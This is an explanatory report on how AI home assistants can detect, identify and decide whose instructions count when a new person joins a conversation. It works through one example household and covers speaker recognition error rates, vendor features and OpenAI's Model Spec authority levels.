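# How AI assistants should treat people who join a conversation partway through

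## The situation: one assistant, several people in the room

A home assistant is a program that people talk to through a speaker or small screen, usually in a kitchen or living room. It waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", picks up the speech that follows, and replies aloud or on the screen. For years, people mostly used it for short tasks such as setting a timer, playing a song or checking the weather. Newer versions run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and can hold a long conversation, keep a family calendar and buy things. Someone who walks in partway through a conversation may listen, interrupt, ask for something else or contradict the person who started it, so the assistant needs a way to decide how to treat them.

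In February 2026, 35% of US adults had a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*. The market research firm Parks Associates put the share at half, but it counted households with internet access rather than adults and included smart displays, as Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported. Neither figure includes visitors who talk to other people's devices without owning one, or shows how often two people end up in the same conversation. Still, a household shares a kitchen speaker in a way that it doesn't share a phone, so most households of two or more will presumably run into the situation before long.

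Voice assistants built on language models are spreading quickly. Amazon has opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US and reports tens of millions of users. A Prime subscription covers the whole household. Google is still releasing its equivalent, Gemini for Home, in stages. *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists twenty countries and ten languages with early access. Once a home switches, everyone in it gets the new assistant immediately, and the home cannot switch back.

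Apple released its overhauled Siri later, with iOS 27 in September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). This "Siri AI" runs only on newer hardware, and *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) gives the full list. In November, Apple released HomeView, a $299 home display with Siri AI built in. It sells in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, India and a few other countries, but not in the EU, according to Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026). Some of Apple's other home products had to wait for the new Siri, according to MacRumors' *Which Apple Home Devices Get Siri AI, and When* (2026). In Apple's launch announcement, marketing chief Greg Joswiak promised a device that a whole household can share and that still feels "completely personal" to each person, two aims that conflict whenever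 more than one person is in the room.

Late arrivals are harder to handle than they used to be because these products can keep listening after a request. Older assistants generally needed the wake word before each request, which signaled that somebody was addressing the device. With Alexa+, a person says "Alexa" once, and the conversation stays open for as long as the blue light bar is on. Google's Continued Conversation setting keeps the assistant listening for a few seconds after each answer. The next person to speak while the assistant is listening may not be the one who started the conversation, and may not be talking to the assistant at all.

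### Ana's kitchen

In one example household, Ana is using the kitchen assistant to plan a surprise party on Saturday for her partner, Ben. The device runs on her account, so she is the *account holder*. She has dictated a guest list and is halfway through ordering decorations when Ben walks in. He recorded his voice on the device months ago, so he is an *enrolled user*, someone whose voice or face it can recognise. Their nine-year-old daughter Mia, who has never enrolled, follows him in and asks the assistant to order her a costume. Tom, a visitor, asks it to play some music and then to read out the shopping list so that he can pick up a few things in town.

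The device treats both Mia and Tom as *guests*, meaning speakers it does not recognise. The word fits Mia poorly, since she lives there, but the device cannot tell from an unfamiliar voice alone whether the speaker is a resident or a visitor.

The assistant has to decide what to do before Ben says anything, because it is in the middle of reading out a list of his friends. It can carry on, stop, or move the list to the screen, but Ben can see the screen too, and a sudden silence would also give a little away. If he then asks what is happening on Saturday, he is asking about his own weekend on a device he uses every day, but a full answer would ruin Ana's plan.

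Mia's request involves money and is unrelated to the secret. The assistant has to decide whether someone whose voice it can't identify may spend from Ana's account, and whether to behave differently because the voice sounds like a child's.

Playing Tom's music does nobody much harm. Reading him his shopping list would also be harmless if he were alone, but it includes forty candles and a banner, and Ben, who is standing next to him, might guess that a party is planned. So the assistant has to work out who will hear the answer as well as who asked for it.

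All of these decisions presume that the assistant has noticed a newcomer in the first place, which is a technical problem of its own.

### Whose instructions count, and whose interests

The terms account holder, enrolled user and guest describe a person's relationship to the device. Other terms describe a person's role in the assistant's decisions. A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions the assistant should act on. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. Ana is a principal, and so is the company that built the product, which gives the assistant standing instructions before anybody in the house has spoken. Anyone else who is present or affected is a *non-principal*, whose instructions carry no authority of their own but whose interests may still count. A *bystander* is a non-principal within range of the microphone or camera, whether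 or not they speak to the assistant. The friends on Ana's guest list are non-principals but not bystanders, because they are nowhere near the kitchen.

The two vocabularies do not match exactly. Enrolment lets the device identify Ben as the speaker, but that does not mean he may open, change or cancel whatever Ana has been doing. He is ordinarily a principal, with his own music and reminders, but his authority over the party plan is doubtful at best.

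Whose instructions count is also a separate question from whose interests count, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Ana had hired a caterer instead. The caterer takes orders from Ana and not from Tom, but a caterer who knew that Tom was allergic to nuts would be wrong to serve him nuts, whatever Ana had ordered. The reverse mistake, treating people's instructions as binding because their interests matter, is just as common. An assistant ought to care whether Mia is safe and not needlessly upset, but that doesn't make her order for a costume binding.

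Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the distinction to work in a formal model. They observe that when existing systems involve several people, the extra people mostly supply information for one user's task. If the assistant asks Ben when he is free so that it can fill in Ana's calendar, Ben is a source of data. He becomes a principal, in their sense, when the assistant has to serve aims of his own. With a single principal the agent's problem is simple to state: each possible action *a* has a utility *u(a)*, and the agent picks the action with the highest. With N principals the problem becomes

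$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

Here $U_1(a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves the first person, given their private information and level of authority, and $w_1$ is the weight given to that person. The other terms are defined the same way for everyone else. The agent may choose only from the set $\mathcal{F}$, which depends on the information people have shared and on an explicit policy. The policy has two kinds of hard rule. When two requests conflict, the one from the person with more authority takes priority, and the agent may not reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

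Roughly, the sum represents people's interests and the constraint represents their authority. Telling Ben about Saturday would raise his utility and lower Ana's, but if the party plan is part of Ana's private information, the second rule rules out that action before the assistant weighs their interests.

This works only if somebody has written the rule, so the formula fits an office better than a kitchen. Yang and colleagues specify the weights and the policy from outside, and their simulated users have job titles and authority levels from 1 to 10. Ana and Ben have no assigned levels. The sum also includes only users, each of whom is a principal, so it leaves out a bystander who has asked for nothing. Tom's nut allergy would have to be added as an extra constraint or counted as part of what Ana wants, and the second option fails if she has forgotten about it.

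### Why most assistants assume one user

Some of the difficulty comes from the format of a model's input. A chat model receives a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The usual roles are *system* or *developer*, for standing instructions from the company that builds the product (the developer); *user*, for what the person using the product says or types; and *assistant*, for the model's own earlier replies.

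These labels can also rank instructions. In the programming interface that OpenAI offers to other companies, instructions in the developer or system role take precedence over those in the user role. This is part of the ranking that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command. There is a role for the company and one for the user, but none for a second user. If Ana's kitchen assistant worked this way, Ana, Ben, Mia and Tom would all speak in the same role, and the label would give them all the same authority.

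Yang and colleagues compare three ways of laying out the messages. The ordinary one has a single user. The second keeps the single user role, but the developer writes names into the text, so one user message might hold Ana's request and then Ben's, each preceded by a name. The third gives each person a role of their own. None of the interfaces they tested offered the third, so they used the second, and tried marking speakers with the word "says", with a colon, and with XML tags.

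OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface had an optional name field for telling apart participants who share a role. A programmer who relied on it for a group chat found that the newer Responses interface rejected the field as an unknown parameter. The programmer's post on the company's forum, *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, asked how the model was now supposed to tell people apart. The basic message form in OpenAI's reference has fields for content, role, phase and type, but not for a name. This doesn't matter much, since the name field only helped to tell speakers apart and didn't give any of them a different rank. Amazon, Apple and Google may also have their own ways of passing a speaker's identity to their home assistants.

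According to Yang and colleagues, the deeper problem is that training follows the same pattern. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions normally put every instruction in one user role. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, produces one distribution of responses for a given input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then typically reduces people's preferences to a single score. No stage of training gives the model an explicit representation of who is who, of trade-offs between people, or of information that only some of them may see. They suggest that without a rule for settling conflicts, the model may side with whoever words a request most assertively or appears most often.

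Language models can still follow a scene with four speakers, since their training includes many plays and novels. The same researchers found that leading models have some ability to handle several users without special training. But a name in the text doesn't establish the speaker's authority. It may be clear that Ben said to cancel the banner but unclear whether he is entitled to cancel it. A name doesn't prove identity either. If Tom says he is Ana, his message arrives in the same role as hers, and the model has to judge his claim on whatever other evidence the developer has provided.

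### What a newcomer can become

Tom would have remained a bystander if he had come in and said nothing to the device. Ben is an ordinary principal when he asks for a reminder of his own. Many roles are possible between these two, and products already use some of them.

Apple's older speaker, the HomePod, can recognise up to six users, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Each can have their own music and, with a further setting, their own messages and calendar. Guests can play music, set timers and ask for the weather or the news. When a guest asks for a song, it plays from the primary user's account and doesn't affect that person's taste profile. So the HomePod would act on Tom's instruction, but only for a small range of tasks. To join the recognised group, a person needs an invitation from the home's owner and, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition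 and Personal Requests*, their own iPhone or iPad. A nine-year-old without either remains a guest, like Tom.

Google, by contrast, lets whoever manages the household either open voice search of the home's camera history to guests and children or limit it to people whose voices the system has matched. Whether a guest can ask what happened in the house that afternoon therefore depends on a setting the guest has never seen.

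Google's filter for sensitive topics applies to guests by default, so it would cover Mia even though the device does not recognize her voice. But Ana can turn the filter off for everyone except children whose voices the device matches. Mia would then hear unfiltered answers because she had never enrolled.

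## Noticing and identifying a new speaker

A smart speaker with only microphones can't detect a newcomer until that person talks, because the audio techniques that assistants use to tell people apart all work on speech. If Ben stands in the kitchen for a minute without talking, the device may read out half the guest list in front of him.

Once Ben speaks, the device has to determine whether someone has called it or it is still listening after the last request. It also has to determine whether his words are meant for it, where his voice starts and Ana's stops, and whether it recognizes the voice. Mistakes in one step carry into later ones. For example, if the software runs Ben's speech together with Ana's, even a very good voice matcher will put one person's name on the other's words.

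### The wake word and the open microphone

A wake-word detector continuously processes sound and outputs a yes or a no. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Echo looks for acoustic patterns that match the chosen word, and by default it doesn't store or send any audio until it finds them. It then signals that it is recording and starts streaming to Amazon's servers, where more powerful software rechecks the same audio. If the second check doesn't confirm the wake word, Alexa stops processing and closes the stream. The name "Alex", or an "Alexa" on the television, can trigger the device, which Amazon calls a false wake. The detector can also miss a real wake word, but then the speaker can just repeat it.

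*Homebot* (2026) describes much the same sequence in a research assistant. Software in the home listens for the wake word. When it detects a match, the assistant plays a short acknowledgement, opens a session and starts speech recognition. This step doesn't depend on who spoke, so Tom can wake Ana's device as easily as she can.

Wake words are reliable. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in controlled conditions, more than 99% of wake-word activations are genuine.

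Wake words help less once an assistant keeps listening after a request, as the newer ones do. Amazon calls this Follow Up Mode and turns it on for anyone who joins Alexa+. On some Echo Show devices, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if they are facing the screen and in view of the camera. Amazon describes a failure in which someone asks Alexa a question, hears the answer, then turns to talk to another person in the room, and Alexa treats the remark as a follow-up. A newcomer makes this more likely. If Ben walks in just after Ana has asked what forty candles cost, her next words will probably be for him.

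A device that waits for a wake word activates by mistake only when it hears a sound resembling that word. When the microphone stays open, any speech in the room can cause a mistake, so the device's ability to tell when people are talking to it matters much more.

### Whether the speech is meant for the device

Addressee detection means deciding whether to act on a stretch of speech or ignore it, often using a record of the last few seconds. Sometimes the words don't show who is being addressed. "Turn that on" could be a request to the assistant or to Ben. Kim and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to devices than to each other, though that difference may shrink as assistants become easier to chat with.

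Their own system makes the decision before any software transcribes the speech. It first uses several microphones to locate the main voice and turn down sound from other directions, such as a television. A small neural network then estimates from the sound alone how likely it is that the speaker is addressing the device, giving a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. A third component looks back over the previous eight seconds and produces a multiplier $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1. The device passes the speech on only if

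$$\alpha \cdot c \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold, normally 0.70. After a confirmed request $\alpha$ rises towards 1, and while people are chatting with each other it falls towards 0.

Suppose the network gives Ben's first remark a confidence of 0.75. If he speaks right after one of Ana's requests, when $\alpha$ is 0.97, the product is 0.73 and the device accepts the remark. If he speaks in the middle of a family conversation, when $\alpha$ is 0.5, the product is 0.38 and the device ignores him. The history behind $\alpha$ includes earlier confidence scores, whether anyone was speaking, and the gaps between utterances, but not who was speaking. Ana's recent request therefore makes the device more likely to respond to Ben.

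Kim and colleagues tested the system on 60 hours of English recordings from homes and offices. With sound alone, it caught 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of the speech it passed on was meant for it, giving an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. Adding a camera to capture posture and gaze raised the score to 0.95. The camera helped most in difficult conditions. With four people and loud background noise, it raised the score from 0.74 to 0.88. Removing the eight seconds of history lowered the camera version's score from 0.95 to 0.57. The test set deliberately includes many ambiguous remarks, which makes history look more important than it would be in a quieter home.

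These scores make the system seem more accurate than it would feel in use, because most speech in a home isn't meant for the assistant. Kim and colleagues give an illustrative hour with 100 stretches of speech, of which 8 are for the device. The camera version catches 93% of those 8, or about 7.4, and lets through 2.1% of the other 92, or about 1.9. So roughly one in five of its responses would be to speech that wasn't addressed to it. With a television on, the false trigger rate rises to 7.8%, and by the same arithmetic nearly half of its responses would be mistakes.

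The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers work for Attention Labs, which makes the system, and they used the company's private recordings. Also, only one person in each session talks to the device while the others hold a side conversation, so the test measures how well the system ignores bystanders but not how well it responds to a newcomer who wants to join in.

In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to Ana's kitchen, in that anyone in the room could ask for help. They had a language model write 2,000 scenes with three or four people and an assistant called Aria, turned the scripts into synthetic speech, and played them to eight speech models with public weights. Every scene has one request that Aria should answer. In one version the speaker uses Aria's name, and in the other only the context shows whom they are asking.

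The best of the eight, MiniCPM-o 4.5, started a new reply to about 95% of the requests and spoke up after only 4% of those meant for another person or device, but fewer than half its answers were correct. When someone in the room settled a question while it was still answering, it stopped in time 56% of the time. Another model, PersonaPlex, stayed quiet in only 4% of the windows that called for silence.

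None of the eight responded significantly more often when the speaker used Aria's name. MiniCPM-o may be following the context, since it mostly stays out of other people's exchanges, while PersonaPlex talks almost all the time. Ma and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with every speaker labelled. It responded to 95% of the requests that named Aria but only 30% of those that didn't. People usually join a conversation without saying a name, so a newcomer may have trouble getting an answer from a cautious assistant. These results all come from synthetic English speech, and a real kitchen, with a tap running and people talking over each other, would presumably be harder.

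### Splitting the audio by speaker

Speaker diarization cuts audio into stretches and labels each one "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, without identifying who the speakers are. Many systems do this in stages. They find the speech, cut it into short segments, represent the voice in each segment as a list of numbers, and group segments with similar numbers. Others use a single neural network for the whole job.

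A home assistant needs a version that works while people are still talking. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) covers one example, the streaming version of a system called Sortformer. This version keeps a small store of voice descriptions, ordered by when each person first spoke. When Ben says his first words, they should match nothing in the store, and Sortformer adds him as the next speaker. It has then detected a newcomer but can't yet identify him. Sortformer was designed for up to four speakers.

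The usual measure of quality is the diarization error rate, or DER. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{false alarm}} + T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{confusion}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

The three terms on top are the time the software labels as speech when nobody is speaking, the speaking time it misses, and the speaking time it assigns to the wrong person. The bottom is the sum of each person's speaking time, so one second of two people talking at once counts as two seconds.

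Suppose part of a conversation in Ana's kitchen contains 50 seconds of speech. The software treats one second of clattering plates as speech, misses three seconds in which Mia talks over Tom, and attributes four seconds of Ben's speech to Tom. The DER is 8/50, or 16%. Only four of those eight seconds are speech attributed to the wrong person, and the DER alone doesn't show that proportion.

On phone calls, meetings and broadcasts, current systems score in roughly that range. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages, and the best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had a DER of 11.2%. In *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), five diarizers scored between 12.0% and 18.9% on online Spanish classes. Most of the errors in the Lanzendörfer tests were missed speech, typically about a third of a second where someone starts or stops talking. A gap that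 short hardly affects a long question, but it could remove most of a one-word request such as "stop".

Diarization is much harder in homes. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) compared eight diarizers on recordings from a single distant microphone. The best one had a DER of 18% on office meetings and 30% with added background noise. On real dinner parties in homes, its DER rose to 68%, and the worst system's reached 93%. People at dinner talk over each other a lot and sit at different distances from the microphone.

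The dinner-party figure comes from only two sessions with eight people in all. Vispute and colleagues also scored strictly, counting every error, whereas Lanzendörfer and colleagues allowed a tolerance of a quarter of a second around each change of speaker. The single microphone also matters, because a product with several can separate sounds by direction. In Attention Labs' test, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81 without that step. So 68% is probably too pessimistic for a good home assistant, but the office figures are almost certainly too optimistic.

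Vispute and colleagues also checked whether each person kept the same label over time when the software started without knowing anyone. The systems split the twelve people in the office meetings into between 14 and 75 separate identities, and the eight diners into between 16 and 80. An assistant with this problem might treat Tom as a new visitor every time he came back from the garden. The researchers work for Foyer, whose own system was one of those compared and had one of the lowest counts in both cases.

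### Matching a voice to a person

Speaker identification tries to put a name to the voice. During enrolment, Ben reads out a few phrases or just talks to the device for a while. A neural network turns the recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that two recordings of one person come out similar and recordings of different people come out different. The device stores the average of Ben's embeddings. When someone gives a command, the device turns it into an embedding $q$ in the same way and compares it with the stored embedding $e_k$ of each enrolled user $k$ by *cosine similarity*:

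$$s_k = \frac{q \cdot e_k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e_k \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The device picks the enrolled user with the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold, the device accepts the match. Otherwise, it treats the speaker as a guest.

*HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for very low-power chips. Its embeddings have 32 numbers, and enrolment takes one minute of speech. To steady its decisions, the device averages its latest three windows of three seconds each before comparing the result with the enrolled voices. This works well while one person keeps talking. But unless the device clears the average when the speaker changes, it will blend Ben's first words with Ana's last ones, so a newcomer is most likely to be misidentified just as he joins.

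The threshold can fail in two ways. A *false accept* treats a stranger as an enrolled user, and a *false reject* treats an enrolled user as a stranger. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the two rates at a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{FAR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{impostor attempts accepted}}{\text{all impostor attempts}}, \qquad \text{FRR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

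Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Researchers can use this single number to compare systems, but a product can use any threshold, and the right one for a lock would be very different from the right one for a music player.

Neither rate includes cases where the device mistakes one enrolled user for another. In Ana's kitchen that may be the worst error, since a device that mistakes Ben for Ana could tell him about the party.

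Addy and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on 20 simulated households, each made up of people with the same accent. The table shows how often HyVox picked the right household member and its equal error rate for telling members from guests. The last column gives the equal error rate for an ordinary compact neural network, which needs about 7.6 times as much energy as HyVox.

| Enrolled users | HyVox: right member | HyVox: EER | Ordinary network: EER |
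|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 98.0% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 13.2% | 2.4% |

There is little need to give up this much accuracy to save energy in a smart speaker that is plugged into the wall, so the last column is the better guide to what a kitchen device could achieve. Both systems get worse as more people enrol, because a guest's voice is more likely to resemble one of the enrolled voices.

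The growth is easy to calculate if the comparisons are independent, meaning that a mistaken match with Ana makes a mistaken match with Ben neither more nor less likely. Suppose the false accept rate is 1% for each comparison. With $n$ enrolled users, the chance that a guest matches at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

This is 3.9% for four enrolled users and 5.9% for six. These figures assume that matches are independent, which is not quite right, because a guest who sounds like Ana may well sound like her sister too. But for four users the true figure must be between 1%, if the same guests match everybody, and 4%, if no guest matches more than one person.

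A device can compensate by raising the threshold as the household grows. When Addy and colleagues enrolled twenty users but kept the threshold that suited two, HyVox accepted 32.1% of guests.

### Voices that are hard to match

Short commands are hard to match to a speaker because they contain so little of the voice. In *DAME* (2026), a standard system had an equal error rate of about 1% on full-length recordings. With five seconds of speech for enrollment and one second for testing, the rate rose to 4.3%, and a training method designed for short speech lowered it to 3.3%. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports higher rates for one-second clips, 10.3% for the comparison system and 8.3% for its new method. People joining a conversation often start with about a second of speech, such as "yes", "stop" or "cancel it", and "cancel it" can do harm if the device attributes it to Ana.

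Emotion also changes a voice. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) examined acted speech and found an average equal error rate of 8.3% when people spoke neutrally both at enrolment and in the test, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded afraid. These averages cover twelve models, including five not trained to recognise speakers, so a proper recognition system should do better. The researchers also warn that they could not verify all the details of how the data was produced. Still, it is plausible that fear makes a speaker harder to recognise. This is a problem for a home assistant because people enrol when they are calm, and the device might fail to recognise them in an emergency.

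Relatives are likely to be harder to tell apart than these tests suggest. The households in the HyVox study share an accent, but Addy and colleagues assembled them from a public collection of recordings, so their members are presumably unrelated. Real siblings also share anatomy and ways of speaking. Children's voices change as they grow, so an old enrolment gradually stops matching. Amazon updates its stored model of a voice over time, and Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains how to record a voice again.

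Poor enrolment leads to more errors later. Vispute and colleagues compared two ways of building voice profiles from 20 office meetings. When they used only stretches with one person speaking, 41% of the words were wrong, missing or credited to the wrong person, compared with 68% when they allowed overlapping speech. This matters for products that learn a voice from ordinary conversation, as Alexa can, because Ana may try to enrol while Ben and Mia are talking in the background.

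Published error rates mostly describe strangers who aren't trying to fool anyone. An imitation, a recording or an artificial copy of a voice is a different problem, because a good copy gets a high similarity score and a stricter threshold will turn away the real person too. Some systems therefore add a separate check for whether the sound comes from a live person or a loudspeaker. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes one that uses the multiple microphones in a smart speaker. It was right 99.84% of the time for people who had enrolled with it. Like ordinary identification, it was less accurate for people who hadn't, at 92.97% overall and 74.53% for one of them.

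### How sure the assistant needs to be

Error rates don't settle how far the device should trust a particular match, because that also depends on who usually talks to it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 commands in Ana's home come from enrolled users and 10 from guests. The device wrongly rejects 5% of the commands from enrolled users, and it mistakes a guest for one or other of the enrolled users 4% of the time in total. Assume too that each command is an independent trial, so that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. On average the 100 commands divide like this:

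| | Treated as enrolled | Treated as a guest |
|---|---|---|
| 90 from enrolled users | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 from guests | 0.4 | 9.6 |

The device treats 14.1 commands as coming from guests, but about a third of those (4.5) come from enrolled users, such as Ben when he has a cold. Of the 85.9 commands it treats as coming from enrolled users, only 0.4 come from guests, which is less than half of one percent. In this home, a recognised voice is therefore strong evidence that the speaker is enrolled, while an unrecognised voice is only weak evidence of a guest. Real errors would also cluster, since the device might reject Ben for as long as his cold lasts.

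If half the commands on the night of the party come from guests and the error rates stay the same, only 5% of the speakers treated as guests are enrolled users. But 4% of those treated as enrolled are guests, about nine times the usual share. The device would need some indication that visitors were in the house to allow for this.

How much confidence is enough depends on what the speaker wants. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker is someone the device should act for. Acting correctly brings a benefit $B$, acting for the wrong person has a cost $C$, and doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is

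$$pB - (1-p)C$$

and this is positive when $p$ is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Playing music by mistake does little harm. If $C$ is a tenth of $B$, then $p^*$ is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. On an ordinary day, a speaker the device fails to recognise still has a 32% chance of being an enrolled user, so it should play the song. Unlocking the front door by mistake could do a thousand times as much harm as unlocking it correctly does good, which makes $p^*$ 1000/1001, or 99.9%. Even when the device recognises the voice, the chance is only about 99.5% on an ordinary day and 96% at the party, so the door should stay locked.

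The exact harm values are guesses, but the conclusion about the door doesn't depend much on them. With the error rates above, a recognised voice is enough on an ordinary day as long as the harm from a mistake is no more than about 214 times the benefit. At the party, the limit drops to about 24 times. Neither limit accounts for someone deliberately copying a voice.

Other arrangements can change $B$ and $C$. If Ben has a key in his pocket, unlocking the door for him saves only a few seconds, so $B$ is small and the required confidence goes up. Refunds lower $C$. For example, Amazon accepts returns of accidental digital purchases within seven days. The device can also ask for more evidence. Amazon lets households require a spoken code for purchases, though other people in the room may overhear it and use it later.

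To get $p$ from a similarity score, developers have to work out from test recordings how often matches with that score are correct, then adjust for how many guests the home has. They shouldn't use the score itself as $p$. In the HyVox tests, the threshold for equal errors was 0.78 with two enrolled users and 0.83 with twenty, and neither number means a 78% or 83% chance that the match is right.

The same trade-off applies to deciding whether someone is talking to the device. When Kim and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.70 to 0.82, false triggers fell from 7.8% to 3.4% with a television on, but the overall F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.92 because the device missed more genuine requests. They had chosen 0.70 by testing values on separate recordings.

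### What Amazon, Google and Apple offer

All three companies' assistants can recognise several people by voice, and Amazon and Google also sell displays that recognise faces. Each device's response to an unfamiliar voice depends on the request.

| | Amazon Echo | Google speakers and displays | Apple HomePod mini 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Voice ID, plus visual ID on some Echo Show displays | Voice Match, plus Face Match on the Nest Hub Max | Voice |
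| Number of people | Its voice ID page gives no limit | One voice profile per Google account; homes with more than six people should choose whom to enrol first | Six |
| Unfamiliar voice | Can buy things unless the household restricts purchases | Gets music and video through an enrolled user's services | Gets music through the primary user's account, as on earlier HomePods |

An Alexa voice ID is a model of a person's voice that Amazon stores on its servers. Amazon deletes the model if Alexa hasn't recognised the voice for 18 months, so a relative who visits every other Christmas would have to enrol again each time. Visual ID does the same for faces, with the same time limit. According to PPC Land, it works on the Echo Show 8, 10, 15 and 21. These devices let Alexa recognise Ben when he comes near, before he speaks, but only if he has enrolled his face.

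An Echo's ability to recognise speakers also depends on the account holder's privacy settings. If Ana chooses not to save voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on her account, and Alexa can no longer tell her from Tom by voice. Voice purchasing is on by default. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists an option to accept orders only from recognised members of the household, which would stop Tom from ordering, and would also stop Ben whenever Alexa fails to recognise him.

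According to Google, when a guest asks for music, its assistant uses the default service of the first person who set up Voice Match on the device. For YouTube, it plays from that person's account. If the guest names a service that this person hasn't linked, it uses one belonging to another enrolled user. It treats enrolled users who haven't linked a service of their own the same way. A false reject therefore matters little when Ben asks for a song, because he still gets music, though perhaps from Ana's account.

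In June 2026 Google updated Gemini for Home to make it better at ignoring speech that isn't meant for it. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the assistant now wakes by accident less often and filters out more background speech during Continued Conversation. It also ends the conversation when someone says "Stop" or "No thanks" after a follow-up question. *Gemini en Google Home identificará las voces y los rostros* (Europa Press, 2026) gives a similar account. Neither article gives error rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much has changed. Neither mentions a check on who is speaking, so Tom could presumably end Ana's conversation with the assistant, perhaps by accident if he says "No thanks" to a drink.

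The same update changed how Google's home cameras recognise familiar faces. According to McNeal, the system now automatically updates its example pictures, and on the most expensive plan it also uses clothing and other signals when a face isn't visible. Clothing is a reasonable clue within a single day, but it would be a poor basis for letting someone in.

Apple's HomePod mini 2 went on sale on 30 October 2026 without Siri AI, the company's new assistant, as Christoffel (2026) had reported it would in *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*. On 1 December, Pandey (2026) reported in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta* that owners could try a test version that handles personal requests, with general release expected later that month. Like the older HomePod, the speaker supports up to six users and opens a person's messages, calendar and music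 when it recognises their voice, according to Jadhav (2026) in *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI*. If the speaker mistook Ben for Ana, it could open her calendar for Saturday.

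## Whose instructions count under published model specifications

Even an assistant that always recognised Ben would need rules for what he may tell it to do. Some of these rules are product settings, such as Amazon's option to take orders only from recognised voices. Others come from the company that trained the language model inside the assistant. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave, both in its own products and in products that other companies build on them. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what any model does.

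Suppose a developer has built Ana's kitchen assistant on one of these models. The developer's instructions don't cover visitors or partners, so the model has only the Spec to guide it.

OpenAI revises the Spec every few months. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 revision reorganised the top of the ranking and added rules for assistants that take actions, and the October 2025 revision clarified when a model may follow instructions it finds in outside material. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt largely with teenagers, and a bigger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

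This section describes the rules as worded on 27 October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". However, Newsroom America mentions an updated explanation of how the model should resolve conflicts, so individual sentences may have changed. Conclusions that depend only on the ranking are therefore safer than those that depend on a particular phrase.

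### The six levels of authority

OpenAI gives every instruction an *authority level*, a rank that determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. There are five levels, plus a category for material with no authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | In Ana's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | A ban on helping anyone build a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A rule that varies with the user's age |
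| Developer | The company that built the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | "Help with household tasks only" |
| User | The people using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | "Order forty candles" |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Avoiding swear words |
| No authority | The model's own earlier replies, results from tools, quoted text, images and audio | An instruction hidden in a web page of party tips |

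People have to override a user-level default explicitly, but they can override a guideline just by implying that they want something different. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though nobody has mentioned swearing.

If Ana had only asked for a guest list and the assistant had volunteered not to mention the party to Ben, that promise would have no authority, because the model's own replies are in the bottom category. Ana's own words would still have authority, and so would anything the assistant could reasonably infer from them, such as the need to keep a surprise party secret from the person it is for.

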